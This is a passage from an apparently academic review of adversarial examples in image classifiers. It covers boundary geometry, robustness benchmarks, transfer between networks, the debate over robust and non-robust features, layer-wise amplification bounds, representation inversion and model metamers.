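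Tanay and Griffin found that the tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every detail of its training data. They measured the tilt as the angle between the learned weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. The weakly regularised classifiers fitted the training images almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and much smaller perturbations could fool them. These perturbations looked like fine noise, as they do for GoogLeNet. With more regularisation, the perturbations were visible and looked like smooth digit strokes.

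They suggested that overfitting causes a nonlinear form of tilting in deep networks. The linear experiments make this plausible, but they don't test it on deep networks. The proof for random networks also shows that small adversarial perturbations can exist without overfitting. And a perturbation made for one network often transfers to another. That would be surprising if each network had overfitted in its own way, but less so if they all tilted along the same low-variance directions. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

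Tilting and linearity are compatible explanations. Linearity lets many small changes add up, and tilting can put the boundary close enough to an input that a small total change crosses it.

### The boundary around an image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied two residual networks on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the closest point on the decision boundary, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions.

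The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as the number of directions increased. The changes became noticeable only after about 50 directions for the ordinary networks and about 20 for the adversarially trained ones. So the boundary is close to an image across a large continuous region, which fits the linear explanation much better than scattered pockets. Only boundary points with valid pixel values were counted, however. These covered at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the robust one, so the boundary may be farther away in the remaining directions.

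Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. Mądry and colleagues had expected a robust boundary to be more complicated, because it has to go around a box of allowed changes at each image. The finding and the expectation could both be right if the boundary is flat near each image but complicated overall.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explored the regions on either side of the boundary by using gradient ascent to turn random noise into images that a network assigned to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along only about 10 to 20. If every class region extends in nearly every direction, any image is likely to be close to all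 of them.

Across 18 networks, classes with lower-dimensional regions tended to be farther from other images, and networks with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. These are correlations, and the two properties are hard to separate. If a small change can turn almost any noise into a confident "cat", the collected images will vary nearly as much as the noise. The high dimension may therefore be another way to describe the vulnerability to small changes, rather than a cause of it.

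*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews earlier proofs about whether classifiers can avoid adversarial examples in high dimensions. According to these proofs, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if each class is spread widely enough over the space of possible images, but they are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of that space. People can still recognise the perturbed images correctly, which suggests that natural images are closer to the second case.

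### How robust image classifiers are now

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if all four fail. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed where these fail. Limits on how much each layer can amplify a change can provide guarantees that sufficiently small perturbations won't change the classification.

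Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on RobustBench, the standard public ranking, with ordinary classifiers:

| Images and budget (max norm) | Best robust model under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

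The CIFAR-10 result is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for the same budget, although they used a different attack. But the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under a perturbation that people can easily ignore.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The last column exaggerates this loss, because the best ordinary models use different designs and sometimes more data. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the ranking may not include the latest progress. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports higher accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images when adversarial training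 also uses the internal representations of an image generator.

Much of the recent improvement has come from more data and computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, describes a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ operations. The model's developers estimated that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes this ceiling partly to perturbed images that also fool people, which are not a fair test of a network. Reaching the ceiling by the same method would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

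## What transfer between networks says about learned features

Adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, even ones trained from different random initial weights. If a perturbation worked only because of accidents in one network's weights, it should harm another network no more than random noise of the same size. Any extra harm must come from something both networks learned or from a similarity in how they learn.

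### Networks trained on separate images

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, on the first half. They trained network C, which had the same architecture as A, on the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images.

They then found the smallest change to each test image that fooled one network, and tested the other two networks on the changed images. They repeated the test after scaling the changes up from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1. The table shows the error rates:

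| Test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest change that fools B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Smallest change that fools C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Change for A, scaled to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Change for B, scaled to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Change for C, scaled to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
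| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, adversarial perturbations made for network A transfer only weakly to network C, causing 5.9% error compared with 2.4% for noise. Making the perturbations about two thirds larger (the paper gives the increase as 40%) raises the error to 43%. Noise of the larger size still has almost no effect, so the direction of the perturbation must matter.

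Two linear classifiers show why the result depends so much on scaling. Suppose an image lies 1 unit from both decision boundaries, and the cosine of the angle between the classifiers' weight vectors is 0.6. The shortest step across the first boundary covers only 0.6 of the distance to the second, but a step 1.67 times as long in the same direction reaches both. The smallest change that fools one network therefore understates what two networks have in common, because the search stops as soon as it crosses one boundary.

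The training images seem to have mattered more than the architecture. The scaled perturbations made for A fooled B, which had learned from the same images, much more often than C, which had the same architecture. But only three networks were tested, and transfer could be stronger in one direction than the other, as the unscaled results for A and B show. Both halves of the training data also came from MNIST, so although shared training images can't be the only cause of transfer, shared statistics of handwritten digits could still explain it.

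Szegedy and colleagues also tested adversarial examples across six MNIST classifiers, and some of the results look like transfer but aren't. A heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples built on a network with two layers of 100 units, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

### One perturbation for many images

Transfer experiments test the same adversarial image on different networks. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and constructed single perturbations that cause misclassification when added to many different images.

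A universal perturbation would be unsurprising in a two-class linear classifier, where the gradient of the score is the same for every image, so one change pushes every member of a class towards the boundary. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, so a universal perturbation can work only if many images are close to a boundary in the same direction.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for both findings. They argued that adversarial perturbations alter patterns that help to classify images correctly but that people can't see. Separately trained networks would tend to learn the same patterns because they are in the data.

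### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. This is broader than the usual meaning, since no network has to represent f. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
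- A useful feature is robust if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still at least some γ > 0 when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ for each image.

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.8 for one feature, and an attacker can lower that average by 0.3. The feature is robust because its average under attack is still positive, at 0.5. Suppose another feature averages 0.5, and an attacker can lower that average by 1.2, to −0.7. This feature is useful but non-robust, because under attack it points to the wrong class.

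Ordinary training rewards both robust and non-robust features, because both help to predict the labels. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features. This would help to explain why robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images.

### Training on relabelled adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
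2. Choose a target class t for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one, so that cats become deer.
3. Use PGD to find a small change that makes the network classify the image as t. The L2 norm of the change is at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per colour value.
4. Label the changed image t.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

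To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A network that learned only what a person can see would do no better than chance with random targets, and would nearly always be wrong with fixed ones. These are the accuracies on unaltered test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
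| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones of unequal size, and 118 of the 203 are dogs. If the test set keeps those proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

The CIFAR-10 result is strong evidence that the perturbations contain information about real images. It also suggests that overfitting isn't the whole explanation of adversarial examples, because accidents in one network's weights wouldn't help another network recognise new photographs.

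Ilyas and colleagues also linked this result to transfer. They trained five architectures on a dataset built by attacking a ResNet-50 with fixed targets. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. Five architectures is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if transfer depends on shared non-robust features.

In a companion experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained normally on the altered images was partly robust.

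Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The new network, trained on filtered images, correctly classified 42.2% of CIFAR-10 images under attack at a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training on the original images and 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Changing the data can therefore make a network more robust, but only to very small perturbations. The researchers also found signs that the new network had learned non-robust features again, even from the filtered images.

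### Leakage and learning from mistakes

With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. Half the images with each label are cats and half are dogs, so without the attack the feature would average 0 for both labels. The attack raises the average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for images labelled "dog", and a network can learn from this small difference.

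In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that such leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out that leakage can't explain the results with fixed targets. There, every image labelled "cat" is a dog, and the feature averages −0.9, which still points to the wrong class. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

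Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, arguing that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it still generalised to the correctly labelled test set.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that wrong labels can reveal what the model that produced them has learned. If a model mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, a new network trained on that mistake can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. They consider this the same process as in their own experiment. But a green background is visible, so Wallace's result doesn't require invisible features. In the earlier experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes without looking for any resemblance to the image, so the useful information had to come from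 the perturbation.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but hardly ever transfer. The attack looks for a change δ that minimises

loss(f, x + δ, t) + average of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target class and y is the correct class. The fᵢ are ten networks with the same architecture as f, trained from different random weights. The second term penalises any change that also misleads these ten.

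On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack and ordinary PGD both succeeded against f on about 99% of images. PGD's examples made a newly trained network predict the target class 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Nakkiran's.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed target label for each class. A network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7% of unaltered test images correctly. A network trained on the examples that didn't transfer classified only 2.5% correctly and gave the target label 75.9% of the time. It had learned what a person would learn from such a set, for example that pictures of cats are called "deer".

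Adversarial examples can also arise when the data has no obvious non-robust features. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images that were all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, with 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but overfitting to the wrong labels made it vulnerable. Once it had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its prediction on almost every test image.

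Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is trivially satisfied. For any robust feature, one can define a second that equals it on every real image but reverses its sign on slightly altered images. The second feature is useful and non-robust, so every dataset with a robust feature also has a non-robust one. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but the relabelling experiment still shows that networks can learn from the perturbations in practice.

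Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, but said they had meant only that fixing these bugs won't remove the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on useful non-robust features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that didn't transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that the vulnerability comes from networks packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

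### How often attacks find bugs

Crawford and colleagues estimated how many adversarial examples are bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the typical difference between real images of the two classes.

For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So successful attacks seem to exploit mostly bugs at very small budgets, and mostly features that other networks share at larger ones.

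The figures for small perturbation budgets probably overstate the share of bugs. As in the 2013 experiment, a perturbation that only just crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's, even if both networks rely on the same feature.

Crawford and colleagues found better evidence that bugs are a separate weakness. They made adversarial examples with Nakkiran's method, then slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured them at random. The network then assigned 85.7% of these images to their original class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

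Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much. At 1/255, it reduced the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%, and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average size of the smallest feature-based perturbation that fooled the network stayed at 0.013 per pixel, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. A training method can therefore protect against bugs without making the network's features more robust.

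### Recognisable shapes in averaged perturbations

If networks share some of what a perturbation exploits, averaging perturbations from many networks should bring out the common part and cancel the rest. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, they attacked 270 networks on ten slightly noisy copies and averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations.

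A perturbation from one network looked like noise, but averaging perturbations across networks often revealed the outline of the object in the photograph. People who saw only the averaged perturbation chose the right class out of 20 for 80.7% of the images, compared with 5% for guessing. These perturbations resembled a negative of the object, so adding them to the photograph reduced the contrast of the object's main features.

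The averages were also strong attacks, lowering the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2% with a change of 0.02 in every pixel. Perturbations from a single ResNet-50 lowered it only to 63.3%, even though that ResNet-50 was one of the four. In an earlier version of the study, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) report that noise of the same size with random signs had no effect.

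Most of the drop in accuracy came from the part of the perturbation that covered the object. When restricted to the object, the averages lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. They lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0% when restricted to the background, even though the background was slightly larger.

These results show that the shared part of a perturbation can be recognisable, which complicates the idea that non-robust features are meaningless to people. They don't show that an individual perturbation works mainly through a recognisable shape, because averaging over 270 networks removes whatever is specific to each one. An outline of the object could also appear because the networks are most sensitive to the pixels there.

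Menn and colleagues suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images partly because the perturbations add recognisable features of the target class. They found such features when the original and target classes were similar. Averaged perturbations gave a Siamese cat a tiger's orange fur and stripes, and gave a hen a larger, redder crest when the target was a cock. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, they say the changes from different networks tend to cancel out in the average. The relabelling experiment includes many such pairs, so recognisable features are probably not the full explanation.

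### Whether non-robust features are useful beyond one dataset

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, raises the question of whether non-robust features are real aspects of the world that people can't perceive. If they are, they should remain useful when conditions change somewhat.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The new networks scored well above chance on unaltered images from all five sets, including 59.24% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Random targets allow leakage from robust features, which may account for some of this accuracy.

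Blurring, compression, noise or altered contrast in the test images reduced the accuracy of these networks to only slightly above chance on every set except the X-rays. Adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it on the changed images from 24.89% to 45.78%. Many non-robust features therefore seem useful only for images very similar to the training images, although artificial changes such as blurring may not represent the differences between hospitals.

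Non-robust features may also mislead a network when nobody has altered the image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust network alone was right on 4.3%. When fine detail was removed from the photographs that only the robust network had got right, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Adding that fine detail to other photographs almost never made the network give the same wrong answer, so these patterns don't work like universal perturbations.

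The set of photographs misclassified by an ordinary network but not by its robust counterpart also differed between architectures. For two architectures, the intersection over union of these sets was usually below 0.15, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. So if non-robust features cause these mistakes, most of the mistakes are specific to an architecture, even though adversarial examples often transfer.

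However, Zhang and colleagues selected photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, so its accuracy started at zero and changing the images could not lower it. Two ordinary networks would also disagree on some photographs, so repeating the comparison with two of them would show how much of the 4.3% is due to robustness.

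## Following perturbations through the layers

A perturbation too small to see in an image must grow large enough by the last layer to change the network's answer. Researchers can calculate how much each layer could amplify it. They can also search for images that produce a chosen representation at one layer, regardless of label, to learn which differences between images that layer amplifies and which it discards.

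### How much a layer can amplify a change

Szegedy and colleagues derived an upper limit for each layer. Adding a change r to the input x of a ReLU layer shifts the layer's sums by Wr. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so

‖max(0, W(x + r) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖r‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, the largest factor by which W can scale a vector's length. A limit like this that holds for every input is called a Lipschitz bound.

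In the toy layer from the first section, W has the rows (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1). Its largest singular value is 2, so the layer can at most double the length of a change to the image. The change (0.05, 0, −0.05) reaches this limit for the grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It has a length of about 0.07 and moves the activations from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), a distance of about 0.14. For the image (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the same change moves the activations by only 0.1, because unit B stays off. The change (0.05, 0, 0.05) doesn't affect the activations for any image, because its two parts cancel in both units.

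If one layer can lengthen a change by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most a factor of L₂, the two together can lengthen it by at most a factor of L₁L₂. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers therefore gives a bound for the whole network. Max-pooling doesn't increase this product, because it can't lengthen a change.

The matrix W of a convolutional layer is huge, but a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately. Szegedy and colleagues could therefore work with one small matrix per frequency (96 by 48 for AlexNet's first layer) and take the largest singular value over all frequencies. These are their bounds for AlexNet, with the running product:

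| Layer | Bound | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Multiplied together, these bounds allow AlexNet to amplify a change by up to about 793,000 times, leaving out the network's contrast-normalisation steps, which have their own bound. Every bound is above 1, so amplification could begin in the first layer.

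A large product of the layers' bounds allows for adversarial examples but doesn't prove that they exist, because the actual amplification may be far smaller. Suppose one layer triples the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Each layer can lengthen a change by at most a factor of 3, so the product of the bounds is 9, but the two layers together lengthen every change by a factor of exactly 3. The amplification reaches the product only if the change leaving each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and if no ReLU removes part of it.

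A small product would be much more informative because it would rule out adversarial examples. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 points. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times the length of the change in the score vector, so the classification can't change if the perturbation is shorter than 10/(√2 × 793,000), or about 0.000009. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is over 400 times smaller than one brightness step in a single pixel, so the guarantee for AlexNet is too weak to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training but didn't report trying it.

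### Perturbing hidden layers during training

If hidden layers amplify perturbations, it might help to train them on perturbed activations as well as perturbed images. Szegedy and colleagues did this with an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They maintained a pool of adversarial examples for each layer's output, used it to train all the layers above, and continually replaced part of it as the network changed. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a penalty on large weights alone and about 1.3% for carefully applied dropout. They saw an improvement only when they perturbed the layers' outputs, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help significantly more than perturbing the input or lower layers. These were initial observations on a small network, not a systematic comparison.

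Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training usually worked better when they perturbed only the input. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method lowered the test error of a maxout network on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. When they perturbed hidden units whose activations had no upper limit, the network made those activations very large.

Scaling up a layer's activations weakens the effect of a perturbation of fixed size. If a ReLU layer multiplies its activations by 10 and the next layer divides its weights by 10, the outputs stay the same, but a perturbation of 0.1 between the two layers has only a tenth of its former effect. The network is no more robust to changes in the image. The 2013 network used sigmoid units, whose activations can't be scaled up this way because they never exceed 1. This probably explains much of the disagreement. In another network whose units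 had limited activations, Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input and perturbing the hidden layers worked about equally well.

They also tried rotating the hidden activations, since a rotation scales with the activations. Training then succeeded, but test accuracy improved much less than it did with perturbed inputs. Perturbing the last hidden layer was a bad idea in every case, because only a linear step and a softmax follow it, and these are too simple to learn to resist the perturbation.

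### Giving one image the representation of another

An ordinary attack only has to move an image across a decision boundary, which leaves open how much of the representation changes. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, set a much harder target. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and looked for an image I that stays close to the source but has the guide's representation at layer k:

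minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(guide)‖² subject to no pixel of I differing from the source by more than δ

Most of the experiments used δ = 10 on the 255-step brightness scale, a barely perceptible change. The main network was CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and the main layer was FC7, its second fully connected layer.

The search never used class labels, but the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs and never gave it the source's. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in FC7. Only 8% of altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. The altered image still looked like the source to a person, with no visible trace of the guide.

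Sabour and colleagues also measured how the change spreads. For several layers, they computed the overlap (intersection over union) between the units active for the source and those active for the altered image. They did the same for ordinary attacks on the label:

| Layer | Overlap after matching the guide | Overlap after attacking the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional 1 | 78% | 94% |
| Convolutional 3 | 60% | 85% |
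| Convolutional 5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

Unlike the Lipschitz bounds, these figures show what happens to particular perturbations. The perturbations build up gradually across the layers rather than in any single one. By layer FC7, the label attack has also replaced most of the active units, though less thoroughly, and its representations are less typical of natural images. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) likewise found that, in the last convolutional layer of the networks it studied, most adversarial images had moved towards real images of the target class.

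An attacker can make the whole list of activations in FC7 represent the wrong picture. This bears on Szegedy and colleagues' first conclusion from 2013, that a network's semantic information lies in the whole space of activations. A layer's representation may be a good guide to the content of natural photographs but unreliable for images very close to them.

The match is partly specific to one network. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class. The method also worked less well on handwritten digits, where Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow changes so large that the guide became visible.

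To find out whether training creates the weakness, Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on CaffeNet with random weights. They divided the remaining distance to the guide by the distance from source to guide, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no progress:

| Layer and weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional 2, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| FC7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
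| FC7, random orthogonal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7, ordinary random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

FC7 was as easy to manipulate in a network with orthogonal random weights as in the trained network. The architecture alone therefore seems to be enough to make FC7 easy to manipulate, which fits Montanari and Wu's proof that random networks have adversarial examples.

Sabour and colleagues found less support for the linear explanation. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source and found the best perturbation for that approximation. It never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance. This is good evidence that the network isn't linear over such a range, but it doesn't refute the linear explanation of ordinary misclassification. A label attack can succeed by pushing the loss in one direction, whereas matching the guide requires switching most of FC7's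 active units off and others on. The gradient at the source contains no information about ReLU units that are off there.

### Turning a representation back into an image

The same kind of search can start from noise and have no source image to stay close to. It then reconstructs an image from its representation, and whatever the layer has discarded should be missing or arbitrary in the reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, minimised

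‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖² / ‖φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

where x₀ is the original photograph and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images. One part of R discourages extreme pixel values. The other, called total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Its usual form produced isolated spikes, while squaring the differences removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from the layers of a network much like AlexNet. Several layers retained photographically accurate information about the image, though each successive layer constrained the reconstruction less. They obtained five different reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores for one photograph, and the network produced practically the same scores for all five.

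One can recover a photograph from its representation even though invisible noise in the image can completely change that representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that adversarial noise has a fine structure that hardly ever occurs in natural images, and their penalty R steers the search away from it. Inversion therefore finds a natural-looking image with a given representation, but some of what makes it look natural comes from R. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trains a second network to produce the reconstruction in a single pass, which takes about 5 milliseconds. This network also learns what natural images look like, so it too can fill in details that the representation lacks.

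A follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), suggests that sufficiently regular representations might not have this instability. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested something close to this by inverting adversarially trained networks with no penalty. They changed one photograph until its representation in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 matched that of a second photograph. With ordinary training, the result often looked almost the same as the starting photograph, as in Sabour and colleagues' attack, whereas with adversarial training it looked like the second photograph.

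To test whether this only reflects the small budget the robust network was trained to resist, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph and gradually relaxed the limit. The ordinary network's representation soon came close to the target's, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was much larger than its training budget. Inversion also worked for photographs from classes the robust network had never seen, so its representation captures more than the classification task requires.

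Engstrom and colleagues' explanation is that people ignore small perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them too learns features closer to those people use. Single units also became easier to visualise. Maximising one unit's activation produced the same recognisable concept from different starting images, without the regularisers that ordinary networks need. That concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Apart from the distance measurements, the evidence consists of example pictures, and the researchers didn't ask people to identify the reconstructions.

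### Different images with the same representation

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed model metamers to people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at some layer of a network but is otherwise free to differ.

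The white image (1, 1, 1) and the image (0, 1, 0), where only the middle pixel is white, are metamers for the toy layer because both give the activations (1, 1). No later layer could distinguish them, because it would receive identical inputs. In a feedforward network, later layers cannot recover differences that an earlier layer discards, so the set of metamers can only stay the same or grow with depth.

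Feather and colleagues made their metamers as follows:

1. Record all activations at one layer for a natural image.
2. Start from random noise.
3. Adjust the noise by gradient descent for 24,000 steps to match those activations, with no penalty on unnatural images.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match better than those of a million random pairs of training images, and the network gives it the same label as the original.

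They left out any penalty because it would hide the differences they wanted to measure. About 20 people per experiment then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people identified 88.8% of natural images.

For most networks, metamers from the early layers were fully recognisable to people and looked much like the originals. Recognition declined with depth in all ten ordinary networks and was close to chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as accurately as they classified the originals. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were no easier to recognise. Two speech-recognition networks showed the same decline when people had to identify which of 793 words they heard.

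Adversarial training made late-layer metamers considerably more recognisable, while training on random perturbations of equal size did not. This gives experimental support to Engstrom and colleagues' pictures, though the metamers were still much less recognisable than natural images. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to the search for an ordinary AlexNet's metamers also helped, but less. For sound, adversarial training worked best when it perturbed a cochleagram, a map of the sound's frequencies over time, instead of the raw waveform. The cochleagram stage was fixed, so the network could not make the perturbation relatively smaller by scaling up the stage's outputs.

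Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across networks and layers, people's accuracy closely followed the average accuracy of the other networks. Many of a late layer's invariances therefore seem to be specific to that network rather than necessary for the task, and adversarial training removes some of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that matching several networks in turn during one search can produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late layers.

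A search from noise finds only some of a layer's metamers. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search for images far from the original that still excite the network in the same way. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks classified these images far more accurately than they classified metamers. So late layers have some invariances that make sense, along with many that don't. An unrecognisable metamer proves that invariances that don't make sense exist, but doesn't show how common they are.

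### Too much sensitivity and too much invariance

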